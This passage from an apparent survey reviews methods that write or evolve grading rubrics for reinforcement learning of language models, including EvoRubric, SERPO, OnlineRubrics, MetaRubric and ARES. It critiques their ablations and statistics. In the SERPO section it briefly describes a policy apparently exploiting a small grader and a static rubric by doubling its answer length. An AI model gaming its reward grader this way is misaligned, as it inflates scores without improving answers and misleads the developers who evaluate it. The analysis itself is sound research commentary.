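Guan and colleagues train the rubric writer with three kinds of feedback. The first is *validity*, for which a frozen copy of the starting model checks each proposed criterion against a list of faults. In medicine, it should reject criteria that conflict with medical guidelines, can't be checked, duplicate an existing criterion, or would suit almost any question. It should also reject criteria that reward mere length or an irrelevant format. The check can miss a false claim if the starting model makes the same factual error.

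The second is *discrimination*, which rewards criteria that distinguish between the eight answers. As in DR Tulu, the training program discards a criterion if every answer gets the same verdict.

The third is *peer agreement*, which compares the verdicts on one criterion with those on the other criteria, so that criterion's verdicts are never compared with themselves. The invented example below measures agreement with a correlation. Both new criteria are valid and split the answers evenly.

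| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the other criteria | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – |
| Gives storage times for each type of insulin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Explains how to carry insulin when travelling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

DR Tulu's filter would treat these two criteria alike, because both have a standard deviation of 0.50. Peer agreement favours the one about storage times. This protects training against arbitrary criteria that happen to split the answers, but it can also put useful criteria at a disadvantage. Advice on travelling may be useful to the patient, and the correlation is zero because the other criteria don't cover it. A criterion that detects a dangerous error in otherwise excellent answers would score even lower.

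Training a rubric writer doesn't guarantee that its rubrics will distinguish between answers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one Qwen3-8B model alternately as policy and rubric writer on a fixed schedule. They tested groups of answers at five checkpoints. Depending on the checkpoint, all the answers in a group received the same reward in 27% to 44% of groups, and the share was highest at the last checkpoint.

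### Updating the criteria against training their writer

The revised version of EvoRubric reports averages over five benchmarks. Two are medical: 500 HealthBench conversations held out from training, and LLMEval-Med, a Chinese test. WritingBench and Creative Writing test writing, and ResearchQA tests science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. It belongs to a different company's model family than either the rubric writer or the training grader.

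| Arm | Criteria change during training | Rubric writer learns | 8B average | 14B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| External evolving | Yes | No | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | Yes | Yes | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Updating the criteria with an untrained rubric writer added 0.29 points at 8B and 0.02 at 14B. Training the writer added a further 3.09 and 2.06 points. Almost all of EvoRubric's advantage over static rubrics therefore comes from training the rubric writer.

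With three runs per arm, the 3.09-point gain would be significant in a two-sided t-test at the 5% level if the standard deviation between runs were below about 1.4, and the 2.06-point gain if it were below 0.9. The repeated setting in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggested a standard deviation of around 0.9 on a single benchmark, and an average over five benchmarks should vary less unless they all rise and fall together. Both gains are therefore probably real. The 0.29-point difference would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.13, which is implausibly low.

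Updating may still have an effect. If the standard deviation were 0.4, for example, and updating had the same effect at both model sizes, the 95% confidence interval for that effect would run from about −0.4 to +0.7 points. A half-point benefit could easily go unnoticed, but a two-point benefit would be hard to reconcile with these results.

The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. In the first version of the study, the 8B external arm scored 1.5 points higher than the static arm on HealthBench and 2.0 points lower on LLMEval-Med. EvoRubric's lead also varied. On ResearchQA, the benchmark closest to research reports, the 14B policy scored 77.31 with EvoRubric and 76.97 with static rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, EvoRubric scored 0.3 points below the external arm.

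EvoRubric's average scores in the first version of the paper were 68.84 at 8B and 70.55 at 14B, more than nine points higher than in the revision. A change that large in both models suggests that the judge or the scoring method changed, so scores from the two versions can't be compared with each other. The first version also ranked the 14B policy above Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on average, but this is little evidence about the choice of rubric because those models had entirely different training. The detailed HealthBench and LLMEval-Med results below all come from the first version.

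### Better criteria, or extra practice for the policy?

The comparison between the external arm and EvoRubric does not isolate the effect of better criteria, because in EvoRubric the same weights generate both the answers and the criteria. Learning to tell good answers from poor ones might directly improve the policy's own answers, even if the criteria were no better. The policy also gets extra training updates from writing rubrics. Guan and colleagues could isolate the effect of better criteria by freezing a fully trained rubric writer and using it to train a fresh policy.

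In *EvoRubrics*, a separate project with a nearly identical name, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the policy and the rubric writer separate sets of trainable weights on top of a shared frozen model, so updates to the writer don't change the policy. They trained on HealthBench and tested on its 1,000 hardest conversations. With a trained rubric writer, the 4B policy earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on the physicians' fixed criteria. With a frozen rubric writer, the policy scored between the two. This suggests that training the writer can help even when it shares no trainable weights with the policy.

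However, Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they rewarded the rubric writer partly for producing criteria similar to the physicians'. This gave the trained writer information about HealthBench's criteria that the frozen one lacked. Without that information, the policy still scored 34.0% on HealthBench. But on a medical test with criteria written by a language model, it scored 41.7%, below the untrained model's 56.0%. Training a rubric writer without an outside reference can evidently raise the policy's score on one medical benchmark while lowering it on another.

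In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a policy whose Qwen3-8B rubric writer learned alongside it did 3.9% better than one trained with rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1. The size of a rubric writer may therefore matter less than whether its training rewards useful criteria. A better untrained writer might still remove the need for training, and GPT-4.1 might do better if it could also read search results, as it could in DR Tulu.

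### Which parts of EvoRubric matter

Guan and colleagues tested the components by training the 8B model on medical questions and removing one part at a time.

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.22 | 68.06 |
| Static rubrics | 47.28 | 69.26 |
| External evolving rubrics | 48.77 | 67.31 |
| EvoRubric without discrimination reward | 48.80 | 70.11 |
| EvoRubric without peer agreement | 51.80 | 70.16 |
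| EvoRubric without memory pool | 52.26 | 69.41 |
| EvoRubric without validity check | 52.42 | 65.81 |
| Full EvoRubric | 53.97 | 70.76 |

Removing the discrimination reward had the largest effect on HealthBench, lowering the score by 5.2 points. The resulting score was almost identical to the external arm's, so training the writer may bring no benefit on this test without a reward for separating the answers. This variant also lacks the filter that discards criteria on which all answers tie, and the table doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the filter. But GRPO doesn't learn from tied criteria anyway, so the missing reward is probably the main reason for the drop.

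The other HealthBench effects are less certain. If these policies' scores vary between test runs as much as GPT-4.1's did in DR Tulu's tests, the gap between two equally good policies on 500 conversations has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. The losses from removing the memory pool (1.7 points) and the validity check (1.6) are less than two standard deviations, and the loss from removing peer agreement (2.2) is only slightly more than two. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty. Guan and colleagues say that removing any component causes "notable degradation", but on HealthBench only removing the discrimination reward clearly does.

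Removing the validity check lowered the LLMEval-Med score by 5.0 points, to below that of the base model. The HealthBench score fell by only 1.6 points, so the larger drop would have been hard to predict from HealthBench alone. Guan and colleagues attribute the LLMEval-Med drop to false criteria that weakened the model's factual knowledge and prevented its English training from carrying over to Chinese questions. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they don't report how many false criteria entered training in this run. The external arm also ended below the base model on LLMEval-Med, by 0.8 points.

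### Expert criteria and checks on quality

Guan and colleagues also started training from the HealthBench physicians' criteria. On the same 500 test conversations, the 8B policies scored as follows:

| Starting rubrics | Static | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the 8B base model | 47.28 | 53.97 |
| Written by physicians | 51.83 | 52.84 |

EvoRubric led static training by 6.7 points with the base model's rubrics and by 1.0 point with the physicians' rubrics. The smaller lead is about one standard deviation of the estimated test noise. Replacing the base model's rubrics with the physicians' raised the static score by 4.6 points, about two-thirds of EvoRubric's 6.7-point lead. Much of EvoRubric's advantage may therefore come from repairing poor initial rubrics. If so, it would help less when a developer already has good ones.

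EvoRubric scored 1.1 points higher when it started from its own rubrics than when it started from the physicians'. Chance could explain this difference, as it could the equally small gap between human-written and model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Guan and colleagues find the result striking and suggest that criteria written by the model may suit its training better than those based on human reasoning.

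Guan and colleagues also had the trained and untrained writers each write criteria for the same three answers to each of 100 HealthBench questions. GPT-4.1, without knowing who wrote which, preferred the trained writer's criteria 74% of the time, which is too lopsided to be chance. The researchers report that the untrained writer often relied on general qualities such as accuracy and fluency. But GPT-4.1 was told to choose the most professional, detailed and discriminating set, and the trained writer had been rewarded for writing discriminating criteria. GPT-4.1 could therefore have preferred detailed criteria that were wrong or medically unimportant.

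The revised version adds human audits of the criteria and a blind human comparison of the answers on 50 prompts. If there are no ties, one method would have to win on at least 33 prompts to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a comparison of this size can detect only a strong preference.

### Why EvoRubric doesn't replicate DR Tulu

The external arm resembles DR Tulu's method, but its gain of at most 0.3 points seems to conflict with the gap of up to 2 points that Shao and colleagues reported. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

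The most important difference is that DR Tulu's rubric writer sees retrieved documents, while in EvoRubric neither the policy nor the rubric writer can look anything up. EvoRubric's external writer can compare the answers but has no new evidence for judging them. If evolving rubrics are useful because they add new information, the external arm should gain little, which is what happened.

The rubric writer was also much weaker. An untrained Qwen3 model with 8 or 14 billion parameters may miss differences that GPT-4.1 would catch. DR Tulu's run with Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and grader doesn't show whether evolving rubrics help with a writer that small, because there was no comparison run with static rubrics and the same model. Most of its gain over the SFT checkpoint could have come from the persistent criteria.

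The training questions differ as well. Guan and colleagues drew training prompts from the same sources as HealthBench and ResearchQA, keeping the test questions separate. Shao and colleagues say their prompts are partly outside the distribution of their benchmarks. About 4,000 of their roughly 9,000 prompts came from the *Rubrics as Rewards* collections and kept their original rubrics. When training and test questions are alike, training with even a mediocre static rubric may teach the model most of what the test rewards, which leaves less for updated criteria to add.

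EvoRubric therefore can't show that DR Tulu's 2-point gap is due to chance, but it does show that changing the criteria during training isn't enough by itself to produce a gain, at least with a small rubric writer and no search. This makes the extra information and the stronger writer more likely sources of DR Tulu's gain than the updating alone. Adding search to EvoRubric's static and external arms, and giving both rubric writers the same documents, would test this directly.

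## OnlineRubrics, SERPO and MetaRubric: other tests of changing rubrics during training

OnlineRubrics, SERPO and MetaRubric report larger gains from changing rubrics during training than Guan and colleagues found with an untrained rubric writer. None of the three uses search, so newly retrieved documents can't explain the gains. But the static rubrics they compare against range from a small model's first attempt to criteria written by physicians, which affects how large the gains look.

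### OnlineRubrics: new criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started from human-written rubrics. Like Gunjal and colleagues, most of them worked at Scale AI. Their training data consisted of 1,500 everyday requests with about 10 criteria each, and 1,864 expert problems in science and mathematics with about 18 each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on each set. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

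1. The current policy answers the question, and so does a control model, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the policy and one from the control model. It turns differences that the existing rubric misses into weighted criteria.
3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
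4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers against the human-written and new criteria together.

The published algorithm starts every step with an empty list of new criteria, so, unlike in DR Tulu, none carry over to the next time the question comes up.

Under its instructions, o3-mini must base each criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge, so a criterion could reward a mistake in that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only a mention of limewater turning milky. Both answers meet it, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. This is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, yet Rezaei and colleagues present it as a desirable detail that the static rubric overlooks.

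Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over many criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let *g*<sub>U</sub> be the training update under the true reward, *g*<sub>R</sub> the update under the rubric, and *w*<sub>I</sub> the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

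The less weight the missing criteria carry, the closer the rubric's update must be to the ideal one. This supports complete rubrics, whether their criteria are written before or during training. The argument also assumes that every added criterion is true, which the one about limewater was not.

### Which OnlineRubrics gains need a model judge

The experiment has several static arms. "Universal requirements" are the fixed item that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist. In the single-answer arm, o3-mini reads the initial policy's answers one at a time and adds criteria. The first two columns show scores on held-out questions under human-written rubrics. The policies tested on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, were trained on the expert problems.

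| Training | Everyday rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Static, written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Static, human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
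| Human-written plus universal requirements | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human-written plus single-answer criteria | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial policy as control | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

The abstract of *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports gains of "up to 8%" over static rubrics. The largest gain is on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose 8.6 percentage points, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics to 55.0%. That gain shrinks to 2.4 points with AlpacaEval's correction for length, so longer answers may explain much of it. The same variant of the method gained 4.1 points on Arena-Hard and 1.9 on GPQA-Diamond.

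GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K are the only tests that don't need a model judge. OnlineRubrics gained 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about four questions, and 0.6 points on GSM8K. Adding the universal requirements to the human-written rubrics gave 36.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 80.1 on GSM8K, and OnlineRubrics' lead over those scores is smaller, at 1.5 and 0.4 points. Rezaei and colleagues averaged four test runs on GPQA-Diamond but mention no repeated training runs. The evidence for OnlineRubrics is therefore much stronger on tests where a model decides which answer is better.

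In the single-answer arm, the rubric writer adds criteria without seeing the current policy's answers. On the held-out human rubrics, this arm still achieved most of OnlineRubrics' improvement over human-written criteria alone, with 1.9 of 2.2 points for everyday requests and 1.7 of 2.3 for expert problems. A longer rubric informed by early sample answers therefore seems to be enough for most of the improvement.

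On AlpacaEval, however, the single-answer arm gained only 1.7 of the 8.6 points, and on Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond it scored below the human-written rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues credit the comparison of pairs, which they say helps a model spot what makes one answer better than the other. But OnlineRubrics also differs in using answers from the current policy. An arm that compared pairs of answers from the initial policy would show which difference matters.

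### SERPO: training on the test questions

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a deployed model keeps training on the questions it receives from users, or in this case from a benchmark. The model has no reference answers, official rubrics or help from a stronger model. For questions with a short answer, earlier methods sample many responses and treat the most common answer as correct. Long answers rarely match, so SERPO has the model write its own rubrics. In the main ablation, the policy is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and frozen copies of the starting model write the criteria and grade the answers.

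The rubric writer begins with nothing but the question. Each time the question comes up, the policy writes eight answers, and the training program usually stores a good, a middling and a bad one, as ranked by the current rubric. On every third visit, the writer reads the stored answers and proposes up to five new criteria. The program then scores the usefulness of each criterion:

$$d=4\,\operatorname{Var}(z)\times\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{C-D}{C+D+T}\right)$$

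*z* is the grader's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well a stored answer does on the criterion. *C* is the number of pairs of answers from different categories that the criterion ranks in the expected order, *D* is the number it ranks in the reverse order, and *T* is the number of ties. A criterion scores zero if all the answers do equally well on it or if it tends to rank bad answers above good ones. These scores set the weights, and the program deletes criteria that stay near the bottom for three rounds in a row.

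In one example, a woman in her third trimester asks about headaches that won't go away. The good answer recommends seeing an obstetric clinician the same day, the middling one suggests contacting a clinician if the headache persists, and the bad one advises waiting until the next prenatal visit. The initial rubric has only a broad criterion about assessment by a clinician, and the update makes it more specific about urgency. This is an improvement, but it depends on the initial rubric ranking the answers correctly. If that rubric had scored reassuring answers higher, the same procedure would have favoured criteria that reward reassurance.

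The ablation compares these arms after 30 passes through 500 HealthBench conversations:

| Arm | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med | Answer length relative to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.30 | 53.81 | 59.82 | 1.00 |
| No rubric evolution | 43.54 | 53.47 | 63.56 | 2.29 |
| Evolution, but the rubric writer also trains | 43.82 | 53.80 | 62.96 | 1.94 |
| Full SERPO | 49.83 | 54.73 | 62.50 | 1.38 |

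Wang and colleagues report that removing rubric evolution, or any one of three other design choices, lowers SERPO's HealthBench score by roughly 12–13% in relative terms. Without rubric evolution, the score falls 6.3 points from 49.83, a 12.6% loss. The model trained without it still gained 11.2 points over the untrained model, compared with 17.5 for full SERPO.

The model trained without rubric evolution also wrote answers 66% longer than full SERPO's. Longer answers usually do better on a benchmark that rewards coverage, so length can't explain why full SERPO scored higher. Test noise is also an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues averaged three test runs, and full SERPO's HealthBench scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. However, they don't mention repeating the training.

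The policy trained on the same HealthBench conversations that appear in the table, although the official criteria stayed hidden until the final evaluation. The questions in LLMEval-Med and MedQA, a multiple-choice test, were not used in training. Full SERPO scored 1.3 points higher than the arm without rubric evolution on MedQA and 1.1 points lower on LLMEval-Med, so their averages across the two tests are almost equal. In this ablation, evolving the rubric clearly helped only on the questions used for training.

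SERPO and EvoRubric also report different results for the rubric writer. In EvoRubric, an untrained writer brought almost no benefit, and training it added 2 to 3 points. In SERPO, an untrained writer added 6.3 points, and training it lowered the score by 6.0. The grader may partly explain the difference with untrained writers. SERPO's static rubric was used with a 4-billion-parameter grader for 30 passes over the same questions, which gave the policy plenty of opportunity to exploit both the rubric and the grader. Answers doubled in length, which suggests that it did. EvoRubric used a much larger grader, so its static arm may have had less exploitation for rubric updates to fix.

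### MetaRubric: clearer wording and different weights

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from the problem that graders give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 training answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content one criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Loose wording is part of the problem. For example, if a criterion says that the answer "considers the patient's location", a grader may accept a remark that guidelines differ between regions, even though the policy should have asked where the patient lives.

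MetaRubric divides training into stages and changes the rubric only between them. GPT-5.4-mini proposes clearer wording for a criterion. The training program accepts it only if the requirement stays the same and the new wording brings the grades for held-out answers closer to a set of reference judgments. The program also shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy often fails:

$$w=\omega\,e^{\tau},\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau+0.1\,(L-\bar L)$$

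Here ω is the original weight, *L* is the group's failure rate and *L̄* is the average failure rate over all groups. If the policy fails one group 70% of the time and the average is 40%, that group's weights rise by about 3% after the stage. A cap keeps each weight within about 20% of its original value.

The method also has parts that don't change the rubric. The grader must check that the required content is present and supported. Each training question has a second version in which one relevant fact differs. The policy also receives a reward if a small model can pass a multiple-choice quiz about the case after reading only the policy's answer.

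On HealthBench, Fan and Yoon started training from the physicians' criteria and used conversations outside the Hard subset. They tested the policies on the 1,000 Hard conversations and reported only scores on the accuracy axis. They also trained a vision model and tested it on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
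| Ordinary GRPO with the initial rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New policy trained on the final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Freezing both the wording and the weights of the rubrics lowered MetaRubric's score by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.40 on MMOral-OPG. But the frozen version also scored 0.7 and 1.2 points lower than ordinary GRPO with a static rubric, so full MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by only 2.46 points on HealthBench-Hard.

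### Training a new policy on the final rubric

These ablations leave two explanations open. A changing rubric may help because it ends up better than the one it started from, or because it keeps changing with the policy. To test this, Fan and Yoon trained a new policy with MetaRubric's final rubric held fixed. If the final rubric is simply better, the new policy should do about as well as the original policy or better, because it has the improved criteria from the first step. It should do worse if the benefit comes from matching the criteria to the policy's current mistakes.

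MetaRubric suits this test because it rewords and reweights criteria without discarding the original requirements. DR Tulu's final active set would be a poor choice because the filter has already deleted many useful criteria. A fair test with DR Tulu would need to give the new policy every useful criterion from the whole run.

The new policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, 0.21 points above the untrained model, which is 5% of full MetaRubric's gain. On MMOral-OPG, it achieved 21% of full MetaRubric's gain. Fan and Yoon conclude that the final rubric isn't sufficient and that the sequence of updates is also valuable. They suggest that requirements emphasized late in training may provide a different signal when they apply from the start.

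When both rubrics stayed fixed, the final one led to lower scores than the initial one on both tests, whether the initial one was used in ordinary GRPO or in the frozen version of MetaRubric. MetaRubric doesn't discuss this comparison. Taken at face value, it means the revisions made the rubric slightly worse for training a new policy. That could happen if stricter wording makes all of an untrained model's answers fail a criterion, so GRPO learns nothing from that criterion.

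Still, it is surprising that such small revisions would remove almost all the benefit of training. Fan and Yoon report that rewording affected 45% of the HealthBench criteria and that the average criterion grew from about 41 words to 46. The requirements stayed the same, and the weights could barely change. Training a new policy on a rubric this close to the original should work about as well as training it on the original.

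Fan and Yoon used one seed per configuration, so an unlucky training run is a serious alternative explanation. The noise estimate from DR Tulu's tests, about 0.7 points for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, is probably too low for a score based only on the accuracy criteria. The final rubric's 0.8-point deficit against the frozen version could easily be noise. The 4.0-point gap between the new policy and full MetaRubric is too large for test noise alone, but no one knows how much scores vary between training runs. The retrained policy may also have lacked MetaRubric's evidence checks or quiz reward, since Fan and Yoon don't specify which parts they kept.

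Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that the rubric must respond to the policy. Perhaps any policy would benefit from starting with loosely worded criteria and moving on to strict ones. Fan and Yoon could test this by training a new policy on the recorded sequence of rubrics, with each change at the same step. If the new policy did as well as the one trained with full MetaRubric, the order of the criteria would explain the result without live adaptation.

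In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and got nearly the opposite result. Their system keeps a record of past answers and rubric changes, which GPT-5.1 uses when it revises the criteria. They compared training with the initial rubric held fixed, the final rubric held fixed, and a rubric that changed throughout. With per-question rubrics, the fixed final rubric recovered most of the gain, and continual changes added only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

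The two systems' results may disagree because the model that analyses the policy's answers in AMARIS also has access to reference answers. New facts can therefore enter the rubric and remain useful when the rubric is held fixed, whereas MetaRubric's revisions may only clarify existing requirements.

SERPO provides indirect evidence that a rubric can improve without a changing policy. In two arms, Wang and colleagues left the 4B policy untrained and gave it the rubric as guidance while it wrote. It scored 27.13 on HealthBench with the initial rubric and 32.06 with an evolving one. Since the policy was the same in both arms, the 4.9-point difference must come mostly from better criteria. However, the model scored 32.30 with no rubric, so the evolving rubric only reversed most of the drop caused by the initial one.

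*RARE* (2026), a study of training models to write scripts, tests a single rubric update. Two branches start from the same checkpoint, one with the current rubric and the other with a revised version, and both rubrics stay fixed for 20 steps. The revised rubric led to higher final scores in all three production styles tested. It was evidently better for the policy at that point, but the test doesn't show whether it would also have been better from the start of training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls it an open theoretical problem to distinguish real improvements in a rubric from overfitting to the current policy.

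### What counts as a static rubric

"Static" has a different meaning in each of the three main experiments, and so does the change that the other arm receives:

| Method | Who wrote the static criteria | What changes in the other arm | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Human annotators | About eight criteria added at each step | 8.6 on AlpacaEval, 1.9 on GPQA-Diamond |
| SERPO | The 4B starting model, from the question alone | Criteria added, reweighted and deleted | 6.3 on HealthBench |
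| MetaRubric | Physicians, for HealthBench | Wording and weights | 3.2 on HealthBench-Hard accuracy |

The gains are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. MetaRubric comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the rubric, because the number of requirements stays about the same. OnlineRubrics and SERPO can also make the rubric longer, as DR Tulu does.

OnlineRubrics shows most directly how comparison with a weak static rubric can exaggerate the benefit of changing rubrics during training. On AlpacaEval, it beat human-written rubrics by 8.6 points and static rubrics from o3-mini by 15.5. On the expert problems, it beat them by 2.3 and 4.4 points, respectively. If Rezaei and colleagues had used only model-written rubrics as their baseline, as many studies do, the benefit would have looked nearly twice as large. GPQA-Diamond is an exception, because o3-mini's static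 rubrics did slightly better there than the human-written ones.

SERPO has the weakest static rubric of the three. Wang and colleagues also trained the same 4B policy on HealthBench's official criteria, which stayed fixed, using a 27B grader. This policy scored 56.14 on HealthBench, 6.3 points above full SERPO. SERPO's evolving rubric therefore falls halfway between a poor static rubric and an excellent one. The comparison favors the official rubric because the policy trained on the criteria used in the test and had a stronger grader. Full SERPO scored 1.1 points higher on MedQA and 2.3 points higher on LLMEval-Med.

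Evolving a rubric can still help when the static rubric is already good. In the revised version of EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues report HealthBench scores of 38.89 with static rubrics from the base model and 41.83 with static rubrics from physicians. Starting evolution from the physicians' criteria raised the score to 44.64, a gain of 2.81 points, compared with 1.0 point in the paper's first version.

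The training algorithm also affects how strong a static baseline is. Fan and Yoon tested Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, without rubric adaptation. The 4B policy trained this way scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard accuracy, slightly above full MetaRubric's 13.02, and 25.72 on MMOral-OPG, below MetaRubric's 26.35. Fan and Yoon didn't test Dr. GRPO and MetaRubric together.

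## ARES and Health-SCORE: shared criteria on health questions

OnlineRubrics, SERPO and MetaRubric all start from criteria written for each question. On health questions, criteria shared between questions can work as well or better. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a higher HealthBench score with a generic list of criteria than with question-specific rubrics. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues at the health company Optum condensed physicians' criteria for individual conversations into 29 shared ones. These worked about as well for training as the originals.

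### Four rewards on the same questions

Li and colleagues make training questions from web documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a document and writes a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in a single pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rejects questions that make no sense without the document, answers that the document doesn't support, and faulty rubrics. The final set has 101,847 questions in ten fields, about 14% of them in medicine and health. The rubrics average 11 criteria, and just over a quarter of these are negative.

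The criteria can be very specific. In the published medical example, an answer earns 10 points for identifying HSV-1, the virus behind most cold sores, and 8 for naming environmental triggers. It loses 10 if it omits the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine.

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, and Qwen3-32B was the training grader. In the ablation, Li and colleagues kept the questions and the GRPO settings fixed and changed only the reward:

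- **Blind judge:** the grader rates the answer without a rubric or a reference.
- **Generic rubric:** the grader applies the same general criteria to every question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
- **Reference answer:** the grader scores how similar the answer is to the reference.
- **Question-specific rubric:** the grader checks the criteria that Gemini wrote for the question.

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming.

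| Benchmark | Blind judge | Generic rubric | Reference answer | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.01 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K | 85.97 | 86.05 | 85.67 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 33.54 | 34.76 | 29.88 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ | 62.16 | 61.90 | 61.40 | 63.16 |
| HealthBench | 44.43 | 45.97 | 50.13 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | 38.84 | 39.19 | 37.12 | 38.24 |
| IFEval | 34.20 | 45.66 | 10.54 | 54.88 |
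| **Average** | 49.53 | 51.79 | 46.25 | 52.69 |
| **Average without IFEval** | 52.08 | 52.81 | 52.20 | 52.32 |

On HealthBench, the reference answer came first and the question-specific rubric came last, 4.5 points behind the generic rubric and 3.0 behind a judge with no criteria. The generic rubric's lead over the question-specific one is too large to be test noise, since its 95% confidence interval is 44.8–47.1 and the question-specific rubric's is 40.3–42.6. On WritingBench, the generic rubric led by one point, but the intervals overlap. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, and each arm appears to have been trained only once.

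The main results table in *ARES* also gives the question-specific rubric 41.45 on HealthBench, but there it is the highest score because the table leaves out the three rewards that did better. The table compares the rubric with other kinds of training, such as continued pretraining on the source documents, which scored 35.04. Li and colleagues count this 6.4-point difference among the largest gains from their method. On the same questions, the blind judge reward scored 9.4 points above continued pretraining, so the gain is no evidence for question-specific rubrics.

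Question-specific rubrics had the best average score, by 0.9 points, and were best or tied for best on five of the seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generic rubric did better on HealthBench and WritingBench, but they argue for question-specific rubrics because these perform well across many kinds of task. That argument depends on IFEval, where question-specific rubrics led by 9.2 points. Without IFEval, the generic rubric has the best average, and the averages for all four rewards are within 0.8 points of each other.

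It isn't clear why these rubrics help so much on IFEval, which tests constraints such as keywords and length. Gemini had instructions to check ideas and facts, and to check exact wording only when the task called for it, so few of the training rubrics can have resembled an IFEval test.

### Why the specific criteria may have lost on HealthBench

Gemini wrote the reference answer and the rubric at the same time from the same document, yet one reward led to a HealthBench score of 50.13 and the other to 41.45. Lack of information can't explain the lower score, so the difference probably lies in how each reward uses the information.

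A question-specific rubric rewards about eight things and penalises about three. Anything else in the answer earns nothing and may trigger a penalty, so the reward gives the policy little incentive to add it. A generic completeness criterion has no such limit, and similarity to a comprehensive reference answer also favours full answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria require something to be present, so the benchmark mostly rewards what an answer includes.

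This explanation would also fit the IFEval results, where the rewards rank in nearly the reverse of their HealthBench order. A policy that has learned to write long, thorough answers will often break a word limit or ignore a required format. The explanation is a guess, though, and the lengths of the four policies' answers would help test it.

The content of the criteria may also matter. A rubric about HSV-1 and amino acids trains the policy to recall facts from documents, whereas HealthBench also tests whether a model asks for missing details or recognizes an emergency. Those habits apply to many health questions, and a general judge may reward them even when a document-based rubric omits them.

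### From physicians' criteria to 29 shared ones

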